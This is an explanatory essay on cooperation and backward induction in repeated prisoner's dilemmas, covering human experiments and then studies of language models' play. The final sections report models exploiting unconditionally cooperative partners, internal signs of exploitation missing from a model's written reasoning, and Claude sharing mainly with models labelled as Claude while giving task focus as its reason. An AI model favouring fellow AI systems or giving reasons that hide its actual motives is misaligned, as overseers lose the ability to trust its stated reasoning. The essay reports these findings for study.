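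Twenty-one laboratories later repeated the experiment. According to *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, when the analysis included everyone, no laboratory reproduced the result on its own, and neither did all of them with their data combined. *Registered replication report* (2017) presents the combined findings and also repeats the original analysis, which left out people who had missed the time limit. In that analysis, the hurried group contributed 10 percentage points more than the delayed group, compared with 15 points in the original experiment.

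Excluding participants who miss the time limit can create such a difference even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose that half the participants would contribute 80% of their money and the other half 40%, however long they have, so the average is 60%. If half of the less generous people miss the ten-second limit, perhaps because they are still working out the rules, and the experimenters drop them, the hurried group's average rises to about 67%. The delayed group loses hardly anyone, because the computer can prevent people from answering early, so its average stays at 60%. The replication's results are consistent with this kind of selection and provide no evidence that time pressure itself made anyone more generous.

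Other attempts have had mixed results. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes three online experiments with eight comparisons between hurried and delayed groups. Hurried people gave more in four comparisons, less in three, and the same in one. Combined, the results show a small, statistically insignificant effect in the opposite direction to what the hypothesis predicts. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) also found no significant effect, even after excluding people who had misunderstood the game.

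Rand's 2016 meta-analysis concluded that the literature supported the hypothesis, but this conclusion depended heavily on who had run the studies. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) notes that 27 of the studies in the meta-analysis varied how long people had to decide in social dilemmas, and that research groups unconnected with Rand ran 12 of these. None of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. The paper also reports a new experiment, designed to get nearly everyone to answer in time and to check that they understood the game. This experiment did find more cooperation under time pressure, which the paper describes as the first independent evidence of the effect. The hypothesis could still be right, but one positive result among so many attempts gives it only modest support.

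One problem is that a ten-second limit is a poor test of intuition. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, explains that experimenters usually start the clock only after participants have read the instructions, because otherwise hurried people might not understand the task. Participants can therefore take as long as they like over the instructions and decide before the clock starts. Ten seconds is also long enough for some reasoning.

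*Rethinking spontaneous giving* avoided this by putting the instructions and the decision on the same screen, with a very short time limit for both. People under this pressure cooperated less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They may have followed a selfish first impulse, or they may have kept the money because they barely had time to understand the rules. Researchers have tried other methods, such as asking people to rely on emotion or reason, but Capraro warns that these can lead participants to act as they think an emotional or reasonable person would.

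### When is it worth stopping to think?

Theory supports the hypothesis better than these experiments do. In 2016 Adam Bear and David Rand published a model in which some encounters are repeated and others happen only once. A player can act on intuition, which leads to the same choice in every encounter, or give up some payoff to find out which kind it is.

Take a player whose intuition is to cooperate, and suppose for simplicity that her partners cooperate too. A share p of her encounters have a future, and in the rest she could gain an amount c by defecting. If she stops to think in an encounter with a future, she finds that cooperating is best and does what she would have done anyway. If she stops to think in an encounter without one, she defects and gains c. Thinking is therefore worth

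(1 − p)c

on average, and she should do it whenever it costs her less than that. If 80% of her encounters have a future and defecting gains 25 points in the others, she should be willing to pay up to 5 points to think. In a world where nearly everyone meets again, she should hardly ever bother.

Reflection never makes this player cooperate more, and it makes them cooperate less only when the game has no future. In Bear and Rand's model, evolution never favours the opposite type, a player who is selfish by instinct and cooperates only after thinking. Where repeated encounters are common enough to make cooperation worth thinking about, an instinct to cooperate achieves the same result without the effort of thinking. Capraro extends the idea to other one-shot games, proposing that people acting on intuition play as if the game were its everyday equivalent, which may be repeated, while people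 who deliberate respond to the actual one-shot game.

If thinking takes abler people less effort, they should do more of it, and the model predicts the results of the first few one-shot games in Spain and the smaller gifts from good reasoners in the dictator games. It also predicts that ability makes little difference to a proposer's generosity when a low offer risks rejection, which is roughly what most of the ultimatum studies found. These results do not depend on rushing participants, so the failure of the time-pressure experiments weakens the model less than it might seem.

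The truck drivers' behavior is still hard to explain with the model. By its logic, an abler second mover who stopped to think would have realized that his partner could no longer help or hurt him, and should have kept his $5. But when someone had trusted them, the abler trainees kept less than the others did. The generous high scorers in Osaka are hard to explain for the same reason, because they too could easily have noticed that giving would earn them nothing. Understanding a one-shot game will lead players to defect if they are already selfish, but it does not make them selfish.

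## What do abler players do when they know when the game ends?

In a game with a known number of rounds, players start with a future to protect and know exactly when it will end. If abler people cooperate because they see what that future is worth, telling them when the game ends should change their behaviour more than other people's.

Kawamura and colleagues made this comparison with 368 adults, aged 18 to 85, who lived near Kansai University in Osaka. They recruited by leaflet to get a wider range of ability than students would provide. After the games, everyone had ten minutes to solve 16 Raven puzzles. The abler players here are those who solved at least nine. The experimenters did not group players by score, so abler and less able players could play each other.

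The table shows how often each group cooperated.

| Game | Abler, all rounds | Less able, all rounds | Abler, opening round | Less able, opening round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, four rounds on average | 38.0% | 29.2% | 49.2% | 34.8% |
| Exactly four rounds | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| Random end, two rounds on average | 22.9% | 26.9% | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| Exactly two rounds | 15.8% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 26.0% |

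Abler players cooperated about 15 percentage points less in games of exactly four rounds than in games that lasted four rounds on average. The difference was only about 4 points among less able players. In the shorter games, a known end lowered cooperation by 7 points among abler players and by less than 2 among the less able.

The four-round comparison is especially clean because grim trigger and always defecting earn the same expected totals whether the game lasts exactly four rounds or four on average. A known end adds the option of cooperating for three rounds and defecting in the last. Anyone who notices this option can also guess that their partner may have noticed it.

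Abler players seem to have planned for the end of the game from the first round. In that round they cooperated 21 points less when they knew the game would last four rounds, while less able players cooperated about 5 points less. A player who thought only about the current round would have had no reason to play the first round differently in the two games.

The abler group's lead in cooperation also disappeared when players knew when the game would end. Abler players cooperated 9 points more than less able players when the game ended at random, after four rounds on average. They cooperated 2 points less when it lasted exactly four rounds, a difference that could be chance, and nearly 10 points less when it lasted exactly two. This is close to the prediction in the first section's table if abler players understand incentives better, and the opposite of the prediction if they have kinder motives.

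Kawamura and colleagues write that abler players cooperated slightly more than the others in random-end games averaging two rounds, but their figures show 22.9% for the abler group and 26.9% for the less able. The mistake is probably in the text, because their separate figures for opening rounds, and for the first game and later games, also have the abler group cooperating less. The inconsistency does not affect the comparison of the longer games.

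The evidence is also less precise than the number of choices suggests. Different people played each version, and the four-round comparison for abler players is between 41 people who knew when the game would end and 48 who did not. The regressions treat choices by the same pair in the same game as related, but not choices by the same person in different games, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. After adjusting for age, gender and personality, the regressions estimate that a random end multiplied abler players' odds of cooperating by about 2.5 in the longer games and 1.8 in the shorter ones. For the less able, the estimates were 1.04 and 1.10, and neither differed significantly from no effect.

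### Returning cooperation when the end is known

Knowing when the game would end also made abler players less responsive to what their partners did. In the random-end games, an abler player's odds of cooperating were about 14 times as high after the partner had cooperated as after the partner had defected. For less able players, they were 1.6 times as high. In the known-end games, the ratios were 3.9 for abler players and 2.6 for less able players.

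These ratios partly reflect earlier play, because people who cooperate tend to receive cooperation and then keep cooperating. Even so, the ratio fell sharply among abler players when they knew how many rounds were left, rather than that another round might follow, which suggests that much of their reciprocity was aimed at gains in later rounds. But the ratio did not fall to one, so some of them still treated cooperative partners better than others. In a two-round game, players can only respond this way in the last round, when it cannot earn them anything.

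Abler players also cooperated more in longer games when the end was known, in 15.8% of choices with two rounds and 22.6% with four. Less able players stayed at about 25%. Backward induction does not explain this, but a longer game makes it more worthwhile to cooperate in the hope that the partner will too, whether the end is known or random. Abler players may have been responding to that, although the difference is no longer significant once the regression controls for the partner's previous move.

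### The last round itself

Kawamura and colleagues do not report how often each group cooperated in the last round. For the two-round games, that rate is twice the average over both rounds minus the first-round rate, and they report both of those figures. Abler players must have cooperated in about 2 × 15.8 − 17.4 = 14% of last rounds, and less able players in about 2 × 25.3 − 26.0 = 25%.

So abler players defected more in a round that both players knew was the last. Mistakes could account for part of the 11-point gap. Suppose everyone meant to defect, but less able players slipped as often as the less consistent players in Nottingham did in the second half of that experiment, and abler players as often as the most consistent. The two groups would then cooperate 8.5% and 2.4% of the time, a gap of about 6 points. Practice did not close the gap in Osaka. Abler players cooperated in 23% of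 choices in the first two-round game and the others in 33%, and over the later games the rates were 15% and 24.5%. In Spain, less able students matched their abler classmates after only a few one-shot games, but less able adults in Osaka still cooperated more than abler ones after about ten games.

The same calculation isn't possible for four-round games because the figures give only the average of the last three rounds. Abler players cooperated in about 21% of those rounds and less able players in about 23%. The abler players' average could be the same whether they cooperated until the third round and then stopped abruptly or cooperated less each round. The timing matters because selfish players with a reputation to protect should cooperate early and defect late, and four rounds leave little time for a reputation to be useful.

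In the ten-round George Mason experiment, cooperation fell from 52% in the first round to 23% in the last, but Al-Ubaydli and colleagues do not break down the last-round figure by test score. They do describe an experiment by Sean Duffy and John Smith (2012) that bears on the question indirectly. People played a four-player version of the repeated dilemma while remembering a number of either two or seven digits. Remembering seven digits left them less mental capacity for the game.

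People remembering two digits tended to cooperate more in the early rounds than people remembering a long number, and their cooperation then collapsed faster in the last five rounds. This is what one would expect if clearer thinking helped people both to build cooperation and to see when it stops being worthwhile. The evidence was weak, though, because the early difference was significant only at the 10% level. Remembering a long number is also a temporary handicap, which may not affect people the way lower ability does.

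Another indirect test compares teams with individuals. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed each move and chose it together. Teams defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation broke down faster over successive games. Their conversations show that they tried to guess when the other side would defect and to do so one round sooner, without considering that the other side might have the same idea. Teams seem to reason further back from the last round than individuals do, but not far enough to defect from the first round.

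Apart from ability, what players know about the game's length also affects how much they cooperate. Güth and Hertwig report an experiment in which players could choose not to learn how many rounds there would be. Pairs without this knowledge avoided the usual drop in cooperation near the end, though their cooperation declined faster in the middle.

### How defection spreads backwards

Players in these experiments usually play many games, each with a new partner, so they can learn from one ending before they reach the next. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, observed this learning in 35 first-year economics and business students in Germany. Each student played 25 games of ten rounds and wrote down reasons for every choice.

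The students had to learn to cooperate before they learned to stop. In the first game, only 2 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then defected steadily once either player had defected. By the thirteenth game, 16 pairs did. Both counts include any pairs who cooperated to the end.

From then on, defection came earlier in the game. On average, students planned their first defection for round 9.2 in game 13 and round 7.4 in game 25, counting a student who never intended to defect as 11. The final averages for groups of six varied widely, from 5.5 to 9.0.

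Selten and Stoecker explain the shift with a simple learning rule. A player whose partner defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round sooner next time. A player who defected first may have done so too early, and may wait a round longer next time. Only 21 of the 585 changes and non-changes they examined contradicted this rule. Each bad ending gave the students a reason to defect one round earlier, so they did not need to reason back from round ten to round one.

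Andreoni and Miller's experiment seemed to contradict this. As players gained experience in its ordinary ten-round games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the twentieth. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the data from this and four other experiments, including Pedro Dal Bó's (2005), with games of two and four rounds, and Bereby-Meyer and Roth's (2006), with games of ten. The table gives cooperation rates in the first and last games of each. The Dal Bó rows show only the games with the payoffs that Kawamura and colleagues later used in Osaka.

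| Experiment | Rounds | Opening round, first game | Opening round, last game | Last round, first game | Last round, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 2 | 32% | 13% | 17% | 5% |
| Dal Bó | 4 | 37% | 34% | 20% | 12% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 36% | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |

In the longer games, experienced players cooperated more at the beginning and less at the end. Embrey and colleagues explain how the first defection can come later on average even as cooperation ends earlier. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a "threshold strategy", cooperating with a cooperative partner until a chosen round and defecting from then on.

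Suppose a player always plans to defect from round five, but at first carries out the plan correctly only 60% of the time. In some early games, she will defect by accident in round one or two. Once she stops making these mistakes, her first defection will come later on average, even though her plan has not changed. The average round of first defection therefore depends on both when players plan to defect and how well they carry out their plans.

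To separate the two, Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment at New York University with up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Across all versions, last-round cooperation fell from 8.0% in the first 15 games to 3.6% in the later ones. In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose from 80% to 88%, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Among pairs in these games whose cooperation survived the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

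Another comparison tested whether people cooperate in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. In both an eight-round game with harsh payoffs and a four-round game with mild ones, players needed to be about 41% confident in their partner for grim trigger to be a better bet than always defecting. Cooperation in the first round was similar in both games, mostly between 40% and 60%, even though the longer game needed twice as many steps of backward induction. So cooperating early in a game with a known end is not a sign of weak reasoning.

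Whether defection would eventually reach the first round is still an open question. Selten and Stoecker could not tell from 25 games. Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer sequences using a learning model fitted to each participant. In three of their four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the fourth, which had eight rounds and favourable payoffs, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after many games, though it was still slowly falling after 1,000.

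### People who refuse to defect first

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues replaced some of this simulation with real people. They recruited participants online to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 people who finished played an average of 375 games each. In each round, both players got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 7 and the other got 1.

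For about a week, first defections came earlier and earlier in the game, as they had in the shorter experiments. From day seven onwards, their distribution did not change significantly from one day to the next.

The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 players hardly ever defected first. In at least 80% of their games during the stable period, they cooperated for as long as their partner did, including in round ten. Mao and colleagues call them "resilient cooperators". Most of the other 58 began the same way but gradually moved to defecting in round ten, nine or eight. From the second day on, the resilient cooperators earned significantly less than everyone else.

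Selfish players had a reason to delay defecting because some of their partners were resilient cooperators, who never defect first. Suppose 40% of players are resilient and everyone else defects from round eight. A selfish player who defects from round seven earns 46 points with either kind of partner. If she waits until round ten, she earns 52 points with a resilient cooperator and 42 with anyone else, which also averages 46. If the others instead defect from round seven, defecting from round six earns her 44 points and waiting until round ten earns 44.8 on average, so she no longer has a reason to move earlier. Over the stable period of the experiment, non-resilient players first defected at about round 8.2 on average.

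By the same arithmetic, if everyone else always defects, a selfish player does better to cooperate once more than one player in ten is a resilient cooperator. Cooperating until round ten earns her 52 points against a resilient cooperator, instead of the 34 she would get by always defecting. Against anyone else, she loses 2 points by cooperating in the first round. Mao and colleagues also found a sharp change at about 10% in simulations with a more realistic learning rule. Below that share, defection spread back to the first round. With a 40% share, cooperation in the late rounds stayed stable for at least 4,000 games.

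This is the reputation model with real cooperative players in place of merely suspected ones.

The experiment was unusually favourable to cooperation. More than 80% of players cooperated in the opening round on the first day, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier studies. Players were anonymous but could work out that they would meet the same people again over the month. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might not last without that expectation. The payoffs also matter. In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, defecting on a cooperator paid 145 pfennigs instead of 60, and only three of the 35 students never intended to defect in the later games.

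### Kindness, confusion or habit?

Some last-round cooperation must come from confusion. Cooperation in the last round is most common among people who have played few games, and it falls even as the same people learn to cooperate more in the first round. Embrey and colleagues cite related evidence from public goods games. Burton-Chellew and others compared people playing against humans with people playing against computers, and found that much of what looks like concern for others in such games was misunderstanding of how to earn the most.

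A decline with experience does not prove confusion. Someone who is glad to cooperate with a cooperative partner may stop after learning that most partners defect at the end. One participant in the month-long experiment described being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds and then starting to defect in round ten, later in round nine and finally in round eight. Most experiments would have ended long before this person changed course, and the early cooperation would have looked like lasting kindness in their results.

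The last-round rate can also understate people's willingness to cooperate. If 40% of players will cooperate to the end with a cooperative partner, and everyone else defects from round eight, only 16% of pairs will contain two willing cooperators. Cooperation in the other pairs will have broken down before round ten, so the last-round rate will be about 16%. It is harder to explain a rate near zero this way, and Andreoni and Miller saw such a rate among their 14 players by the twentieth game.

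Habit may explain much of the less able players' behaviour in Osaka. Over all rounds, they cooperated between 25% and 29% of the time in all four versions, so the length of the game and the way it ended seem to have made little difference overall. They did cooperate more often in the first round when the random-end game was longer. But if they had been cooperating out of kindness towards cooperative partners, they should have responded more strongly to what the partner had just done, and in the random-end games they responded much less than abler players did.

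The resilient cooperators had hundreds of games in which to notice what defecting in round ten would earn, so neither confusion nor ignorance can explain their behavior. In a final survey, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did, despite the temptation to defect first. Thirty-three of them were among the 36 people whom Mao and colleagues had identified as resilient cooperators from their moves. Some said they wanted a good result for both players, and others mentioned fairness or guilt about defecting first. A few gave no reason beyond the rule itself, which sounds more like habit.

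Others said that cooperating made sense for them because the experiment was so long. But the resilient cooperators earned less than the people who defected near the end. They also could not build a personal reputation, because their partners did not know who they were. At most they could hope to keep the whole group cooperative, and one person among about 50 had little influence on that.

The three German students who never planned to defect wrote that they cooperated on principle. They understood the game well enough to explain their policy, and they kept to it while most of the other students were learning to defect earlier. Neither experiment compared this persistence with scores on a reasoning test, so we don't know whether abler people are more or less likely to show it. In the two-round games in Osaka, abler adults cooperated less on average when no round remained, but an average of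 14% could include a few people who would cooperate in any last round with a partner who had treated them well.

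## Do language models stop cooperating when there is no next round?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same games as people. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Ten of the study's 38 games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds, so the models could tell which was the last. The prompt also listed all earlier moves and used neutral letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect".

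Nine frontier (most advanced) models played only against programmed opponents, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that always defects. They met each opponent once per game. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played against one another. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated at the start and end of the ten-round games.

| Model (developer) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
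|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, when it was almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. In round ten, Opus cooperated in 41 of its 72 games, one more than in round nine, while Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 33 of its 61 games to cooperating in none. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also almost completely stopped cooperating.

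Gemini played the way a selfish player who understands the game should. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, while cooperating in the first nine and defecting in the last earns 32. Affonso compares Gemini's play with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also fits, because it often mentions trust and reputation through round nine and turns to defecting in round ten.

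GPT-5 Nano cooperated in at most 2.7% of games in any round. The words "optimal" and "equilibrium" appeared more often in its written reasoning than in Gemini 3 Pro's or Opus 4.6's. By backward induction, always defecting is the best strategy against a selfish, rational opponent, but it earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat. Like the people who always defected at Warwick, GPT-5 Nano gave up points it could have earned by cooperating with a cooperative partner.

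### Why did Claude keep cooperating?

Much of Opus 4.6's last-round defection was probably aimed at partners who had just defected, so its 57% cooperation rate does not mean that it chose more or less at random. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. That share is plausible, since Opus itself cooperated in 56% of games in that round and many of the programmed opponents respond to what it does. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates.

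Gemini 3 Pro may have reciprocated almost as reliably until the last round. It cooperated 77.5% of the time after a partner's cooperation, but this figure includes round ten, where it never cooperated. If 36 of its 61 partners cooperated in round nine, for example, its rate in the earlier rounds was about 86%. The two models differed mainly in whether they still returned cooperation in the last round.

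Opus's behaviour therefore looks more like intrinsic reciprocity, although the future may still have mattered. Its cooperation fell from 79% in round five to 56% in round nine, and it isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much of that drop was a response to the approaching end and how much to partners' defections.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for these Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake. They cite fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. But the experiment can't rule out that they did not apply backward induction. Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason at length before it answers. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model, also ran without it, and its cooperation fell by almost half in round ten. So a Claude model can respond to a known end without extended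 thinking, but this doesn't show that Opus noticed the end and chose to cooperate anyway.

The percentages also combine different games. In one of them, two players draw on a shared resource, and both get nothing if together they take too much. Taking less can therefore be in a player's own interest, even in the last round. This is unlikely to explain the gap between Opus and Gemini, which played the same set of games, but it makes 57% an imprecise measure of how often Opus gave up points for a partner.

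### Capability or developer?

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. Averaged over each developer's models, the rate is about 60% for Anthropic, 35% for Google and 30% for OpenAI. If foresight alone explained cooperation, more capable models should cooperate more while play continues and then stop.

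However, OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, spreads much wider than the gaps between these averages. Affonso ran no formal test of the developer's influence because each developer had so few models. The published rates imply that the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. The evidence that the developer matters is therefore suggestive and comes largely from Anthropic's models.

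Larger models also seem to cooperate more. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 15% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 39% and the full GPT-4.1 54%. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with 70% for its frontier models. But the smaller models also played against one another, so they often had less cooperative partners. Haiku 4.5's partners had defected in half of the preceding rounds, while Opus 4.6's had defected in 28%. With Opus's mix of partners, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first, instead of 37%. That would close nearly half the gap with Opus, which cooperated in 68%.

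Newer models are not reliably more cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3.

The models varied much more in cooperation than in other strategic skills. The standard deviation of their scores was about half the average for cooperation, compared with 6% of the average in coordination games and 11% in games that require thinking several steps ahead. Models with broadly similar strategic skills can therefore differ widely in how they cooperate, and a model's ability to work out which move scores best is not enough to predict whether it will make that move.

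### The same game in different words

Comparing known and uncertain endings is a more direct test of foresight. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models a version of Pedro Dal Bó's experiment with people. Players got 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 10. Some prompts stated the exact number of rounds, while others gave the chance of another round. Dal Bó had rolled dice to decide whether play continued. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

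| Player | Exactly one round | Random end, δ = 0 | Exactly four rounds | Random end, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| Average of the six models | 16.2% | 33.3% | 24.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
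| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 (reasoning) | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |

A game with δ = 0 always ends after one round, so the first two columns describe the same game, and people treated them that way. The models, on average, cooperated twice as often when the prompt stated a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Most of the difference comes from the two Claude models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that words about the future may prompt models to cooperate even when there is no next round.

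No single model behaved much like the people, although the averages in the last two columns look similar to the human ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less with δ = 0.75 than in games of exactly four rounds. The Claude models cooperated far more when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed, but about equally often whether δ was 0 or 0.75. Someone who compared only the games that lasted four rounds, exactly or on average, could easily have concluded that the Claude models cooperate because the game might continue.

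The models marked "reasoning" generate many intermediate steps before they answer. In both one-round games, each cooperated less than the ordinary model from the same developer. Li and Shirado (2025) also found that reasoning models gave less than ordinary ones in single-shot games. This resembles the evidence that smarter people cooperate less when there is no future round. But the paired models differ in more than how long they reason, and judging by the percentages, each model seems to have made only 32 choices in each one-round game.

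The evidence is weaker for the other half of the foresight explanation, that smarter players cooperate more when there is a future to protect. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, and risk dominant when δ is at least 2/3. A player who understood incentives would therefore have had good reason to try cooperating at δ = 0.75, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did. They may have expected their partners to defect, which would have made defecting the best reply. Still, unlike the abler students at Warwick, they did not cooperate more when the game was likely to continue.

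Claude 3.7 also shows that a model can reason at length and still cooperate. In Affonso's repeated games, turning on extended thinking made little difference to how often a model cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

### Changing the chance that play ends

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long players could expect a match to last. The chance that a match ended after any given round was 10%, 25% or 75%, and the prompt included this figure. In seven tournaments, older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against ten programmed strategies. After each phase, the strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored badly lost them.

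The payoffs matched Affonso's standard game, in which cooperation is an equilibrium when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. δ was well above that threshold when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, and well below it when the chance was 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted to the changing conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them in hostile populations. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was more forgiving than either company's models.

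The models also gave nearly 32,000 written reasons for their moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that these often referred to how long the match might last. Such reasoning could still be wrong. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini argued that it should maximise its short-term points because the game might stop. But its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, so returning to cooperation would have earned Gemini more on average.

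The tournaments show that models, particularly Gemini, played differently when a match was likely to end sooner. But the prompt told them to maximise their total score. A model that defected when the end was likely may have been following that instruction competently, so its defection is little evidence of how it would treat a partner without the instruction. A match with a 75% chance of ending may still continue, so the models weren't facing a known last round.

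### Why a hidden ending is no test

Backward induction predicts how players will act only if they know which round is last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct an earlier version of their paper that applied the prediction to models that didn't know. The models exchanged messages while playing 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and they cooperated about 90% of the time through to the end. In the earlier version, they therefore appeared to depart from backward induction.

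However, the prompt gave the current round number but not the total number of rounds. The models had no known last round to reason back from, and conditional cooperation could have been in their interest if they thought play was likely to continue. A model that would always defect in a known last round could have produced the same results as one that never would.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that some models had run out of space and returned empty answers, which the software recorded as fixed moves. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from such errors. These errors can look like a stable disposition because the software fills in the same move every time. Affonso excluded unreadable answers, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

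*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes another experiment with a hidden ending, but the researchers were studying how a model forms beliefs about its opponent. They had a small reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five programmed strategies. They told the model in the prompt that there was a good chance of another round.

The model tended to start defecting once it had worked out that its opponent always cooperated. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It could still expect more rounds, but a selfish player has no more reason to cooperate with a partner who never retaliates than it does in a last round. Anthropic's frontier models treated the same kind of partner very differently in Affonso's games.

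*Tracking Representations* also looked at the model's internal activity and found signs of ideas, such as exploitation and punishment, that were missing from its written reasoning at that point. So when a model writes about fairness in round ten, its words are some evidence of why it cooperated, but they may leave out part of the reason.

### Helping another model

Prisoner's dilemmas are far from the work that models usually do. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how five newer models treated other models in seven realistic settings. The paper defines "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. The study could observe only behaviour consistent with that disposition.

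Averaged over the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour 38% of the time, and the other four models showed it between 27% and 32% of the time. In one setting, a model was using all the capacity of a shared server to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second model arrived. The second model couldn't do any work unless the first gave up places in the queue. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give way. Claude was among the least willing to share resources, though it did better at comforting other models.

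Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the tenth round of Affonso's games. Yet it offered practical help to a struggling peer in 29% of sessions, more than any other model, even though it had its own task and no obvious prospect of a favour in return. A model that defects in the last round of a textbook game may therefore still help others without a reward.

Claude did help less often when helping meant neglecting more of its other work. Cassel and colleagues had it monitor conversations and told it that stepping in to stop one model abusing another would leave a certain number of other conversations unreviewed. In the three of six conversations where this number made a difference, Claude always intervened when it was below three, and less often as it rose towards 200. The loss fell on the other conversations rather than on Claude, so it may have been weighing one duty against another. The experiment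 doesn't show how much Claude would give up of something it wanted for itself.

In another version, Claude could help a peer only by abandoning its own task. It kept working when the peer expressed moderate distress or none, and nearly always helped when the distress was severe. But a model trained to respond to people in distress might do the same without any concern for the other model's welfare.

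Claude's help also depended on whom it thought it was helping. In a resource-sharing setting, it shared with GPT-5.5 51% of the time when the experimenters labelled that model as Claude Opus 4.8, but shared with Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. It usually said that sharing with apparent Claude models was efficient, and that it didn't share with others because it needed to focus on its task. In other experiments, it showed more concern for larger models than for smaller ones. Since Claude's willingness to help is this sensitive to labels, it may not extend to every partner, and Cassel and colleagues suggest that Claude's regard for other models may not be deeply internalised.

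Tewolde and colleagues found in *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, that current frontier models defect by default unless they have mechanisms such as contracts. That conflicts with a simple reading of Affonso's Claude results. The game and the partner may matter as much as the model.

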